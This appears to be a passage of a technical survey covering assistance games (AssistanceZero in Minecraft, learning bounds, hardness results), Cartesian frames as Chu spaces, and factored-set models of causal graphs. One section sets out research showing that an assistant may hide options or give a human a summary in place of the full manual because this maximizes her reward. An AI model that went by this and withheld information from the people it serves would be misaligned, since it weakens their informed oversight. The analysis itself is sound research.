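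Laidlaw and colleagues applied the assistance POMDP to a much larger task than any in the earlier work. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a simulated human builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans and over 20,000 actions, although most actions are unavailable at any given moment. The reward is 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one. The simulated human learned by imitation.

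Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that lets a neural network act many times and adjusts it towards the actions that earned more reward. PPO easily learned to build a house from a known plan, but when the plan was hidden, it produced assistants that did little or nothing. They attribute this to noisy rewards. The reward depends partly on what the human does, and even a sensible guess about the plan is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements and removals are mistakes, so it mainly learns to leave the blocks alone.

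Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates learning to predict from learning to act. It extends AlphaZero, a board-game program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The extended network also predicts the human's next action and the rewards, and the search uses these predictions to plan. The table gives averages for houses that were not used in training.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks placed or removed by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
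|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO had help from adjusted rewards and an additional training objective. Once trained, AssistanceZero did as well without search (80.2 per cent, 158 and 27.3 per cent) as with it.

These figures come from the same simulated human that the assistants trained with, and a best response to a model can be a poor response to a person. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also tested AssistanceZero with real players, and found that the human model was good enough, at least for house-building. The players needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant as much more helpful than one trained by imitating people, and nearly as helpful as a human expert. It also responded sensibly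 to corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks.

### Private observations on both sides

In a CIRL game, the human sees everything the robot sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games without this restriction. A partially observable assistance game (POAG) extends a CIRL game with a set of possible observations for each player. The probabilities of these observations depend on the new state and both actions. The human still knows θ, but each player may see things the other does not.

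Emmons and colleagues note that POAGs are computationally equivalent to two-player Dec-POMDPs, so finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general. A POAG is a two-player Dec-POMDP by definition, and any two-player Dec-POMDP is a POAG in which Θ has only one member. With only one member, the assistant knows exactly what the human wants, but the problem is just as hard, so the difficulty comes from the private observations rather than from uncertainty about the human's goals.

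The coordinator can still turn such a game into a POMDP, but the saving disappears. A prescription now needs an action for every history of observations a player might have seen, not just one for each θ. If a player receives one of two private observations at each step, there are about a million possible histories after 20 steps, and the prescription needs an action for each.

With private observations, even an assistant that shares the human's goal may have reason to hide something from her. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, the human wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. She types a command that lists the available versions. Only some work with the other software on her machine, and only the assistant can see which ones. It cannot send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list before she sees it. Both earn 1 if she installs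 a version that works and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the full list shows five versions and only one works. A human who sees all five has a one-in-five chance of picking the working one. If the assistant hides the other four, she is certain to pick it. Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering with observations if some other action has the same effect on the world and the reward but gives the human a strictly more informative observation. Hiding a version is interference by this definition, and they prove that in some POAGs every optimal policy pair requires interference.

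The human can take the short list at face value, so she does not need to know any prearranged code. If she does know the assistant's policy, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one, because every version on it is both available and compatible. A safety rule that examined each action separately would forbid the best policy in this example. Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies, which accounts for what the human can infer from the policy, and prove that every POAG has an optimal policy pair without such interference.

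The assistant hides versions because it knows something that it cannot tell the human. If it has no private information, as in a CIRL game, some optimal policy pair involves no interference. The same is true if it can send the human unlimited messages without penalty. Emmons and colleagues point out, however, that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

These guarantees assume that the human plays optimally. If she makes mistakes, an assistant can gain from withholding information even when neither player has a secret. In another of the paper's examples, the human chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual tells her which setting is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. With the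 manual, she picks the better setting 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9 per cent of the time when it is worth 7, for an average reward of 3.86. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4 and picks it 98 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 3.93. An assistant that maximizes her reward therefore shows her the summary.

### Learning over repeated play

Solving one of these POMDPs requires knowing the prior, the reward function and, in an assistance POMDP, the human's policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who instead have to learn to work together over T rounds. In each round, the human sees a θ and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ, then responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

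Unlike in CIRL, the assistant in this game sees the reward, and θ can change from one round to the next. Finding out what the human wanted last time may therefore be of no use, but the assistant can learn which response to each of her actions tends to yield high reward, and so, in effect, what her signals mean.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players with the best fixed policy pair that anyone could have chosen with hindsight. They define

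α-assistance regret = α × (total reward of that pair) − (total reward of the players).

Their algorithms run in polynomial time and keep this regret at order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, for α = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63. The players' average reward therefore approaches at least 63 per cent of what the best pair would have earned. The bound on the shortfall per round shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

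The human's algorithm repeatedly computes a plan for both players from the past values of θ, but rarely changes it, which gives the assistant time to adapt. The assistant runs a separate learning procedure for each human action and adjusts quickly when the best response changes.

The result is useful only over the very long run. The bound grows with the number of actions, and with three actions for each player and a hidden constant of 1, it becomes informative only after more than ten billion rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

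Players also do better here if they agree beforehand on a codebook that assigns an assistant policy to each string of human actions. The human can then announce a change of plan instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it. With this codebook, regret grows only like √T, so halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds. Whether players without a codebook can do as well is an open question.

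Both rates assume that the sequence of θs does not react to the players. In a game where the assistant must guess which of ten values θ has and the human has nine signals, the best fixed pair in hindsight is right in at least 90 per cent of rounds. An adversary who sees the history before choosing each θ can limit the learners to being right in 50 per cent of rounds on average. This is less than 63 per cent of the best pair's reward, so regret grows in proportion to T even against that lower benchmark.

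### Whether CIRL games are easy

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that the factor of 1 − 1/e is the best that an efficient algorithm can achieve. In a simple example, a human needs one of six tools, each equally likely, and can press one of two buttons. The robot sees which button she presses and brings one of three boxes. One contains tools 1, 2, 3 and 4, another contains 1, 2 and 5, and the last contains 3, 4 and 6. The best plan assigns the two smaller boxes to the two buttons, so the human always gets her tool. A planner that starts with the largest box can cover only five of the six tools.

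The best plan is to choose the two boxes that together contain the most tools. With many boxes and buttons, this is the maximum coverage problem, and it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best coverage. Every coverage problem can be turned into an assistance game in this way, so assistance games are at least as hard. For the learning problem, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that, unless RP = NP, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time per round can achieve a higher α with regret that grows polynomially with the size of the game and no faster than T^(1 − c) for some constant c > 0. Most computer scientists doubt that RP = NP, because randomized algorithms could then solve every problem in NP quickly.

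In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described finding an optimal CIRL pair as significantly easier than solving a general Dec-POMDP. This is compatible with the 2026 result because their comparison is based on the number of hidden states, while the 2026 result concerns running time as a function of the numbers of preferences and actions. Each added preference multiplies the number of rules the coordinator can choose for the human, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the POMDP can be impractically slow relative to the size of the game.

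The comparison with Dec-POMDPs can be exact for games with a single round, which fits into a CIRL game of two steps, as in the office game. A policy pair is a short table with one human action for each θ and one robot action for each human action. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed table reaches a given average reward, so deciding whether such a table exists is in NP. The coverage argument shows that it is also NP-hard. The corresponding problem for Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete, and NEXP is provably larger than NP. One-round assistance games are therefore easier than general Dec-POMDPs, but no known polynomial-time algorithm solves all of them exactly.

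The hard part of a one-round game is choosing the human's rule and the robot's rule together. Once the human has fixed a rule for pressing the buttons, the robot can count, for each button, how many of the tools that button might stand for are in each box, and bring the box with the most.

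## Identifying Cartesian frames with Chu spaces

A one-round assistance game can be written as a table, with the human's rules as rows, the robot's rules as columns and an average reward in each cell. A Cartesian frame is the same kind of table, but with a possible world in each cell. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 to describe what an agent could do, leaving aside what it wants and what it will do.

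### One definition under two names

A Cartesian frame over a set W of worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a member of W to every pair of options, one from each set. If the agent picks a and the environment picks e, the result is the world a · e. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives the example of someone who chooses whether to leave home with an umbrella without knowing the weather.

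| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

An option can be a whole plan. If she sees the weather before she decides, she has four options.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Always leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
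| Take it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

A Chu space over a set K consists of a set of points, a set of states, and a function that assigns a member of K to each pair of a point and a state. A Cartesian frame is the same structure, with the points called the agent's options, the states called the environment's options, and K called the set of possible worlds. Chu spaces are named after Po-Hsiang Chu, who worked out the general construction as a graduate student in the 1970s. Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher later studied Chu spaces under the name "games".

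In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first post of a series, Garrabrant writes that Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, and that he gives them a new name because he interprets them as being about agency. The name refers to Descartes, and Pratt had already used Chu spaces in *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics* to address how mind and body could interact if they are as different as Descartes believed.

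The translation is therefore an equivalence that preserves everything, because it changes only the terminology. Since there is nothing to prove, the match is not evidence that two lines of research have converged. Church and Turing, by contrast, started from different definitions, and it took a proof to show that they agreed.

### Maps between frames

The maps between frames also come from Chu spaces. A morphism from a frame C = (A, E, ·) to a frame D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions that run in opposite directions. The function g sends each option of C's agent to an option of D's agent, while h sends each option of D's environment to an option of C's environment. They have to satisfy

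a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

Let C be the first umbrella table and D the second. Let g send "take it" to "always take it" and "leave it" to "always leave it", and let h send rain to rain and sun to sun. For "take it" and rain, both sides of the equation equal the world "umbrella, rain". The equation also holds for the other three pairs, so (g, h) is a morphism.

There is no morphism in the other direction. Such a morphism would have to match rain with rain and sun with sun, because each world includes the weather, and send "take it only in rain" to a single row of the first table. That row would have to be "take it" to match in the rain column and "leave it" to match in the sun column.

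Garrabrant suggests reading a morphism from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. The equation supports this in one respect, because if option a guarantees that the world lies in a set S, then g(a) does too, since every entry in row g(a) of D also occurs in row a of C. But D's agent may simply have an easier environment. For example, if we delete the sun column from the first table, there is a morphism from the full table to the reduced one. The person in the reduced table can guarantee "umbrella, rain", but only because the table contains no other weather.

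Anyone translating frames into another formalism, as Stuart Armstrong did with his generalised models, has to decide how to treat these maps as well as the tables.

### What counts as the same agent

Suppose the person can carry the umbrella in her left or right hand, and W does not record which. The first table then has two identical rows for taking it, so it has three rows instead of two and is no longer isomorphic to the original. The paper *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) nevertheless counts the two tables as the same situation. Merging a frame's identical rows and identical columns gives its biextensional collapse, and two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are isomorphic. Merging the left-hand and right-hand rows gives back the original table, so the two tables are biextensionally equivalent.

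The coin game, in which Ann uses a lamp to tell Bob how the coin landed, shows how much this can discard. Suppose W records only how the coin landed and what Bob called. The team's frame has sixteen rows, one for each pair of rules, and two columns, one for each side of the coin. Two rows always produce the right call, two always produce the wrong one, six always produce "heads", and six always produce "tails". Merging identical rows leaves four, which are the four rules available to Carol, who plays alone.

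Ann and Bob's team is therefore biextensionally equivalent to Carol. Two conventions, one in which the left lamp means heads and one in which the right lamp means heads, become a single option. Someone studying how Ann and Bob coordinate would want to keep them distinct. If W also records which lamp Ann lit, the two conventions are different rows.

Garrabrant accepts this dependence on W. In *Biextensional Equivalence* (2020), he considers an agent who thinks about either green or red and either goes for a walk or stays at home, while there may or may not be bears outside. There are eight worlds and four distinct rows if the worlds record the agent's thoughts, but only four worlds and two distinct rows if they don't. He likes the equivalence because it relies on differences between worlds, not on anyone's conception of the agent. Anyone who cares about an agent's motives therefore has to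 include them in the worlds.

Merging also discards the number of ways to do something. If a table has one row for leaving the umbrella and two for taking it, one for each hand, a person who picks a row at random takes the umbrella two times in three. After the two rows for taking it are merged, she takes it one time in two. This doesn't matter within the theory, because frames have no probabilities, but anyone who adds them later has to decide how to weight merged rows.

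A morphism from a frame to its collapse has to send each merged column back to one of the original columns, and if there were several, the choice is arbitrary. A commenter on *Biextensional Equivalence* pointed out that the collapse therefore has no canonical map. The equivalence itself does not depend on the choice.

### Operations that came ready-made

In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes most of that post and the next post, on biextensional equivalence, as standard facts about Chu spaces. His contribution there is to interpret each operation as something agents do.

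The simplest operation is duality, which transposes the table so that the environment's options become rows and the agent's become columns. Transposing also reverses every morphism, and doing it twice restores the original. Any theorem about agents therefore has a counterpart about environments, although the counterpart may be hard to interpret because people don't normally think of an environment, such as the weather, as making choices.

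In the product of two frames, the environment chooses which frame applies, and the agent prepares an option for each. For example, suppose it is certain to rain in one frame and certain to be sunny in the other. Each frame has one column and two rows, for taking or leaving the umbrella. Their product has two columns and four rows, one for each pair of options. This is exactly the frame for someone who sees the weather before deciding whether to take the umbrella.

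In the sum of two frames, the agent decides which frame applies and the environment prepares an option for each frame. The sum is the product with the agent and environment swapped, so one can compute it by transposing both frames, taking their product and transposing the result.

The sum operation on Chu spaces had to be altered to suit agents, because it can produce unwanted columns. Suppose that in one frame the person can only take the umbrella, that in the other she can only leave it, and that both have columns for rain and sun. Their sum has four columns, two more than the first umbrella table. In the two extra columns the weather depends on her choice. In one of them, for example, it rains only if she leaves the umbrella at home. Garrabrant calls such columns spurious environments, and in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* he announces variants of the standard operations that can leave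 some of them out.

These operations correspond closely to the connectives of linear logic, which tracks how often a proof uses each premise. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the connection deep, but in 2021 they still listed it among topics that might prove fruitful.

### What an agent can observe

Garrabrant's additions begin with control and observation. Let S be a set of worlds, such as the worlds where the person has an umbrella. An agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S. It controls S if some row also lies entirely outside S. In both umbrella tables, the person controls whether she has an umbrella. In the second table, she also controls whether her umbrella matches the weather.

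Garrabrant defines observation by what the agent could do in response. An agent observes S if, for any two of its options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that amounts to "if S, do a₀, and otherwise do a₁". More exactly, there has to be an option a such that, for every e in E,

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

Let S be the set of worlds where it rains, a₀ be taking the umbrella, and a₁ be leaving it. The required row contains "umbrella, rain" and "no umbrella, sun". The first table has no such row, so the person in it does not observe rain. The second table has this row and a suitable one for every other pair of options, so the person in it observes rain.

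The definition does not mention senses, and it can give surprising results. A bystander with only one option observes everything, because "if S, do the only thing I can, and otherwise do the same" is always available. Suppose we add to the second table a third column in which a meteor strikes before the person is born. She then observes the meteor, since none of her options makes a difference in that column. She also loses control of everything, because every row includes the world with the meteor.

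The main theorem is that no agent both controls and observes the same S, provided that the environment has at least one option. Suppose that an agent observes S and that, in some column e, option a₀ leads into S while a₁ leads outside it. Because the agent observes S, it has an option a that amounts to "if S, do a₁, and otherwise do a₀". If a leads into S in column e, it must have the same result as a₁, which is outside S. If a leads outside S, it must have the same result as a₀, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions, so every column must lie entirely inside S or entirely outside it. But if the agent controlled S, one row would lie entirely inside S and another entirely outside, so every column would contain results both inside and outside S.

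Whether an agent observes something also depends on how much detail W includes. Suppose the person has to look out of the window to learn the weather, and W includes whether she looked. Taking the umbrella in the rain after looking then leads to a different world from taking it without looking, so she fails the test for observing rain, although she can see it. If W leaves out whether she looked, she passes. In the extreme case, W includes so much detail that two different options never lead to the same world. An agent with two or more options then observes only what is settled in advance, because a row that agrees with a₀ anywhere has to be a₀. The definition is therefore useful only when W leaves out some details.

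Garrabrant and colleagues change the level of detail by applying a function to every entry of the table. In their example, someone can ask for chocolate or not, and what she gets depends on what is available. There are four environments: only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, and apples and chocolate. If we replace each snack with how much she enjoys it, 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the kind of fruit no longer matters. Merging identical columns then leaves two environments, one with chocolate and one without.

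### Teams and their members

Game theory usually divides the world into separate players. Garrabrant also wanted to describe agents that contain other agents, as a company contains its sales department. He calls the smaller agent a subagent.

One kind, the multiplicative subagent, is a member of a team. The definition uses three sets of options X, Y and Z, and a function that assigns a world to each combination (x, y, z). The team chooses x and y, and its environment chooses z, so the team's frame has the pairs (x, y) as rows and Z as columns. A member who chooses only x has a frame with X as rows and the pairs (y, z) as columns, because the rest of the team is part of that member's environment. A frame C is a multiplicative subagent of D if, for some choice of X, Y, Z and the function, C is biextensionally equivalent to the member's frame and D to the team's.

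Suppose Ann and Bob can each press a button that rings the same bell, and that W records only whether the bell rings. This is Ann's frame.

| | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Ann presses | rings | rings |
| Ann does not press | rings | silent |

Ann can ensure that the bell rings but not that it stays silent. The team's frame has four rows and one column, because nobody outside the team is involved. Three rows contain "rings" and one contains "silent", so the team controls the bell.

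Chu spaces already have an operation, the tensor, that combines two agents into a team. Its rows are pairs of options, one from each agent. Its columns are the morphisms from one agent's frame to the transpose of the other's, and each morphism is a consistent way to treat what one agent does as part of the other's environment. The bell example has two such morphisms. In the first, Ann's pressing counts as the environment's pressing in Bob's frame, and vice versa. In the second, the bell rings whatever Ann and Bob do, as if a third person were pressing a button, so the team cannot ensure silence.

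The extra column appears because the members' frames alone don't determine the team's frame, and the tensor includes every possibility they leave open. For example, adding a third person who might press would not change Ann's or Bob's individual frame after merging. Garrabrant again uses a variant, the sub-tensor, which can leave out some of the columns.

Under this definition, an agent can also have subagents when it seems to have none. Because the definition works up to biextensional equivalence, Ann in the coin game is a multiplicative subagent of Carol, even though Carol has no partner. A subagent in this sense is a possible division of an agent's choices, and the frame does not record whether anyone has actually divided them.

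An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options, like a driver who commits to never taking the country road. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent combines the two kinds. The larger agent first commits to a subset of its options, and the subagent then acts as one member of the team that chooses among them.

### Whether Chu theory has answered a question about agents

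The identification would be most valuable if a known theorem about Chu spaces settled an open question about agents. Garrabrant and colleagues give no example of this. They prove the results about subagents directly from the definitions.

*Cartesian Frames* comes closest to using the identification with Chu spaces in an argument from duality. It proves, by constructing the necessary maps, that moving part of an agent's choice into the environment leaves a multiplicative subagent of the original. It also needs the mirror result, that moving part of the environment's choice into the agent produces an agent of which the original is a multiplicative subagent, and this follows in one line by transposing the tables. The identification saves only a little work here, since one can check that a transposed table is still a table without knowing about Chu spaces.

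One likely reason for the lack of imported theorems is that Chu spaces are so general. Any function of two arguments is a Chu space. In *Chu Spaces*, Pratt (1999) represents partially ordered sets, topological spaces, vector spaces and many other structures as Chu spaces. Anything true of all Chu spaces must be true of all these structures, so little of it can be specific to agents. Showing that something is a Chu space is therefore a much weaker result than reducing a game to a POMDP, which makes POMDP solvers and complexity bounds applicable.

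Neither Garrabrant nor Ben Pace, who wrote the most enthusiastic review of *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, relies on a theorem about Chu spaces to explain why the work matters. Garrabrant writes in the post that the new perspective seems more important to him than the mathematical structure that captures it. Pace valued the idea that having more agency means being able to force more facts about the world to be true, and he admitted that he did not get this idea the first few times he read the mathematics.

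Identifying Cartesian frames with Chu spaces gave Garrabrant a set of operations whose general properties mathematicians had already worked out, such as the associativity of products and the duality between products and sums. People working with frames can look up such facts in the older literature, but it is a poor source of results about what agents will do.

### Probability, goals and time

A frame lists what might happen but not how likely it is. One can write the office-supplies game as a frame with the possible values of θ as columns, but the best pair's value of 69.27 has no counterpart in the frame because it is an average over θ. Garrabrant and colleagues say that adding a probability measure over environments would be useful for stating that an agent maximizes expected utility, but they leave this to future work.

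They expect goals to be easier to add. One can replace each world with a number for how much the agent values it, as in the snack example. Garrabrant left goals out deliberately, to get a theory of an agent's options that did not depend on what the agent prefers or whether it is rational.

The definition also leaves out time, but Garrabrant hopes to recover it from the structure of the table. An agent cannot control what it observes, and he takes this as a hint that the facts it observes come before the facts it controls.

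Suppose the person with the umbrella chooses tea or coffee, then sees the weather, and then decides whether to take the umbrella. W records the drink, the weather and the umbrella. She has two drinks and four umbrella rules to choose from, so her frame has eight rows. She does not observe rain in this frame, because none of her options is "tea if it rains, otherwise coffee".

Moving the choice of drink into the environment, which Garrabrant and colleagues call externalizing, gives four columns, one for each combination of drink and weather. An option now fixes what she does with the umbrella in each of the four cases, so she has 2⁴ = 16 options. This is her situation after breakfast, when she no longer controls the drink but does observe rain.

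If we externalize the umbrella rule instead, she keeps control of the drink and still does not observe rain, because no option lets the drink depend on the weather. The original table does not record time or mark which choice comes first, but these two results show that she learns the weather after choosing the drink and before deciding about the umbrella.

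## Embedding causal graphs in factored spaces

Garrabrant's next formalism, finite factored sets, is mainly about time, which the definition of a Cartesian frame leaves out. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) presents the formalism as an alternative to causal graphs. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory and gives a map that embeds causal graphs in it.

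### How to read independences off a graph

Judea Pearl developed much of the theory of causal graphs. Each node in a causal graph stands for a variable, and a node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. A distribution factorizes over the graph if the probability of each combination of values is the product, over all nodes, of the probability of the node's value given its parents' values. A graph with such a distribution is a Bayesian network, or Bayes net.

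The rule for reading conditional independences off the graph is d-separation. A route between two nodes X and Y can follow arrows in either direction, and a node in the middle of the route is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) uses a version of the rule in which routes may visit a node more than once. A route connects X and Y given Z if its colliders are exactly the middle nodes that belong to Z. X and Y are d-separated given Z if no route connects them.

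In a graph with arrows from a room's temperature to two thermometer readings, the readings are d-connected through the temperature, and conditioning on the temperature d-separates them. Conditioning on a collider, a variable where two arrows on a path meet, has the opposite effect. For example, suppose two coins have arrows to a variable that records whether they agree. The coins are d-separated until we condition on that variable, which connects them because either coin can then be inferred from the other.

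A classical theorem justifies the rule by showing that X and Y are d-separated given Z if and only if they are conditionally independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes over the graph.

### Factored spaces and histories

A factored space is a finite set Ω written as a product of finite sets, called its factors. Each point of Ω has one entry from each factor. For two coins, Ω is {00, 01, 10, 11}, where 1 means heads, and there is one factor per coin. A variable is any function on Ω, so "the first coin" and "the coins agree" are both variables. A distribution factorizes over Ω if the factors are independent under it.

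Garrabrant's original definition starts with a set that has no coordinates. A factorization is a collection of questions about the set's members such that each combination of answers fits exactly one member. One can factor the four outcomes of two coin flips by asking how each coin landed, or by asking how the first coin landed and whether the two match. Rohin Shah points out in the *Alignment Newsletter* that Cartesian frames also fit this pattern, with the agent's option and the environment's option as the two factors.

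The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it. If the factors are two coin flips, the history of "the first coin" contains only the first factor, while the history of "the coins agree" contains both.

Histories given some event C need an additional condition. A set J of factors now has to meet two requirements:

- within C, the values of the factors in J determine the variable
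- C is itself a product, so that any values of J that occur in C can go with any values of the remaining factors that occur in C.

The history given C is the smallest J that meets both requirements. Suppose C is the event that the coins agree, which leaves the points 00 and 11. The first factor still determines the first coin. But C is not a product of the two factors, because each coin can be 0 or 1 within C, yet the combinations 01 and 10 are missing. Only the full set of factors meets both requirements, so learning that the coins agree enlarges the history of the first coin from one factor to two.

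Without the product condition, the definition would fail. Once the coins agree, either factor alone determines the first coin, so there would be no smallest set of factors. One could also assign only the first factor to the first coin and only the second factor to the second coin. Because these sets are disjoint, one would conclude that the coins are independent given that they are equal.

X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value z of Z, the histories of X and Y given z have no factor in common. The two coins are structurally independent, but not when conditioned on whether they agree.

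Some statistical independences are not structural. If both coins are fair, the first coin is statistically independent of whether they agree, although the two histories overlap. This depends on exact numbers. If the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the coins agree 51 per cent of the time when the first shows heads and 49 per cent when it shows tails. (Garrabrant and colleagues bias the first coin in their version of this example, but that alone would leave the independence intact.)

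Structural time is also defined using histories. X is before Y if the history of Y contains the history of X, and strictly before Y if the history of Y also contains at least one other factor. If X is before Y and the values of the factors are revealed one at a time, in any order, X is never settled later than Y. For example, the first coin is strictly before "the coins agree".

In the talk transcript *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant illustrates structural time with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. If the factors are the cells of the initial board, the history of a cell's state is a square of 9 initial cells after one step and 25 after two. The cell's state after one step is therefore strictly before its state after two. Two cells are structurally independent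 if their squares do not overlap.

### Turning a graph into factors

The variables in a causal graph can depend on one another, but the factors of a factored space must be independent. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give each node a separate factor for every combination of values its parents can take, rather than a single factor.

Let X be whether it rains and Y whether the sidewalk gets wet, with an arrow from X to Y. Shah uses the same example. X has no parents, so it gets one factor. Y gets two, one for its value if it rains and one for its value if it doesn't. These three binary factors give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 points, but X and Y have only four joint outcomes.

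| Does it rain? | Is the sidewalk wet if there is no rain? | Is it wet if there is rain? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no rain, not wet |
| no | no | yes | no rain, not wet |
| no | yes | no | no rain, wet |
| no | yes | yes | no rain, wet |
| yes | no | no | rain, not wet |
| yes | no | yes | rain, wet |
| yes | yes | no | rain, not wet |
| yes | yes | yes | rain, wet |

A point's outcome consists of the weather in the first column and the sidewalk state in the column that matches that weather. Each outcome comes from two points, which differ only in the column for the other weather.

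Suppose it rains with probability 0.3, and the sidewalk gets wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.2 if it does not. These three numbers become the probabilities of "yes" in the three factors. The two points for "rain, wet" have probabilities 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216 and 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054. They add up to 0.27, which matches the Bayes net's 0.3 × 0.9.

The history of rain contains only the rain factor. The history of the wet sidewalk contains all three factors, because a change in any of them can change whether the sidewalk is wet. Rain is therefore strictly before the wet sidewalk. The two are not structurally independent, because their histories share the rain factor.

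A larger graph works the same way. One starts with the nodes that have no parents and follows the arrows, at each node reading the factor that matches its parents' values. A node with k binary parents needs 2ᵏ factors, so ten parents mean 1,024 factors. A Bayes net needs just as many probabilities for that node. But the number of points grows much faster. If the node is binary, those 1,024 factors alone multiply the size of Ω by 2¹⁰²⁴, which is too many points to list in a table like the one above.

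### What the map preserves

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the map preserves the set of distributions, d-separation, and ancestry. A distribution over the outcomes factorizes over the graph exactly when some factorizing distribution on Ω produces it. Two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third exactly when the corresponding variables are structurally independent given those of the third (Proposition 5.5). One node is an ancestor of another, meaning that a path along the arrows leads from the first to the second, exactly when the first node's variable is strictly before the second's (Proposition 5.6).

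Ancestry follows directly from the construction, because the history of a node consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors. To see how d-separation carries over, in particular the collider rule, suppose the two coins have arrows to a third binary node, such as a lamp whose state depends on both. The lamp adds four factors, for a total of six. The histories of the coins contain one factor each and do not overlap. Given that the lamp is on, however, both histories grow to all six factors. This event is not a product, because which of the lamp's factors must have the value "on" depends on how the coins landed.

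The map also preserves arrow directions that we cannot infer from observations. The two thermometer graphs imply the same conditional independences but produce different factored spaces. The temperature is strictly before reading A if the arrows run from the temperature to both readings, but A is strictly before the temperature if they run from A through the temperature to B.

The paper's lemma that distributions on Ω correspond one to one with distributions that factorize over the graph fails when some combination of parent values has probability zero. For example, if it never rains, the factor for "wet if there is rain" can have any probability without affecting the outcomes. The three preservation results still hold because they require only some matching distribution on Ω, not a unique one.

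Garrabrant and colleagues present the classical theorem about d-separation as a consequence of their own theorem about structural independence. But their proof of Proposition 5.5, which connects the two, uses the classical theorem, so the derivation is circular without a direct proof of the proposition. They remark that such a proof is possible.

### Variables that no graph fits

The embedding is strict. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a list X of several numbers, their mean Y, and a variable Z that equals Y plus independent noise. No graph with the nodes X, Y and Z has d-separations that exactly match the conditional independences of their joint distribution.

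In this distribution, X and Z are independent given Y, because the individual numbers add no information about Z once we know the mean. Y and Z are independent given X, because the numbers determine the mean. But Z is not independent of X and Y together.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this contradicts the intersection axiom, which d-separation satisfies in every graph. If Z is d-separated from X given Y, and from Y given X, then it is d-separated from the two together. With three nodes, this can be shown without the axiom. Nodes joined by an arrow are never d-separated, so the first independence rules out an arrow between X and Z, and the second rules out an arrow between Y and Z. Z then has no arrows, so the graph would make it independent of everything.

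A factored space handles this case with one factor for each of three coins. Let X be the outcomes of the first two coins, Y the share of heads among them, and Z the sum of Y and a noise term of 0 or 1 set by the third coin. Given that Y is ½, the history of X contains the first two factors and the history of Z only the third. If Y is 0 or 1, X is already certain and its history is empty. Given X, the history of Y is empty. X and Z are therefore structurally independent given Y, and so are Y and Z given X. Without conditioning, the history of Z contains all three factors and overlaps with the histories of X and Y, as it should.

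Using a graph may lose little in practice. The graph X → Y → Z gives the right distribution and misses only one independence, which anyone who knows that Y is a mean can add by hand. The problem gets worse when a model has many variables that are functions of one another, such as a model of a gas that includes both the energy of each particle and the temperature of the gas.

An older extension called D-separation, with a capital D, also allows nodes that are functions of their parents. Garrabrant and colleagues state that it does not cover their example, but they give no argument. Mayer describes a clearer difference, which is that D-separation uses only the fact that a node is a function of its parents, whereas a history depends on which function it is.

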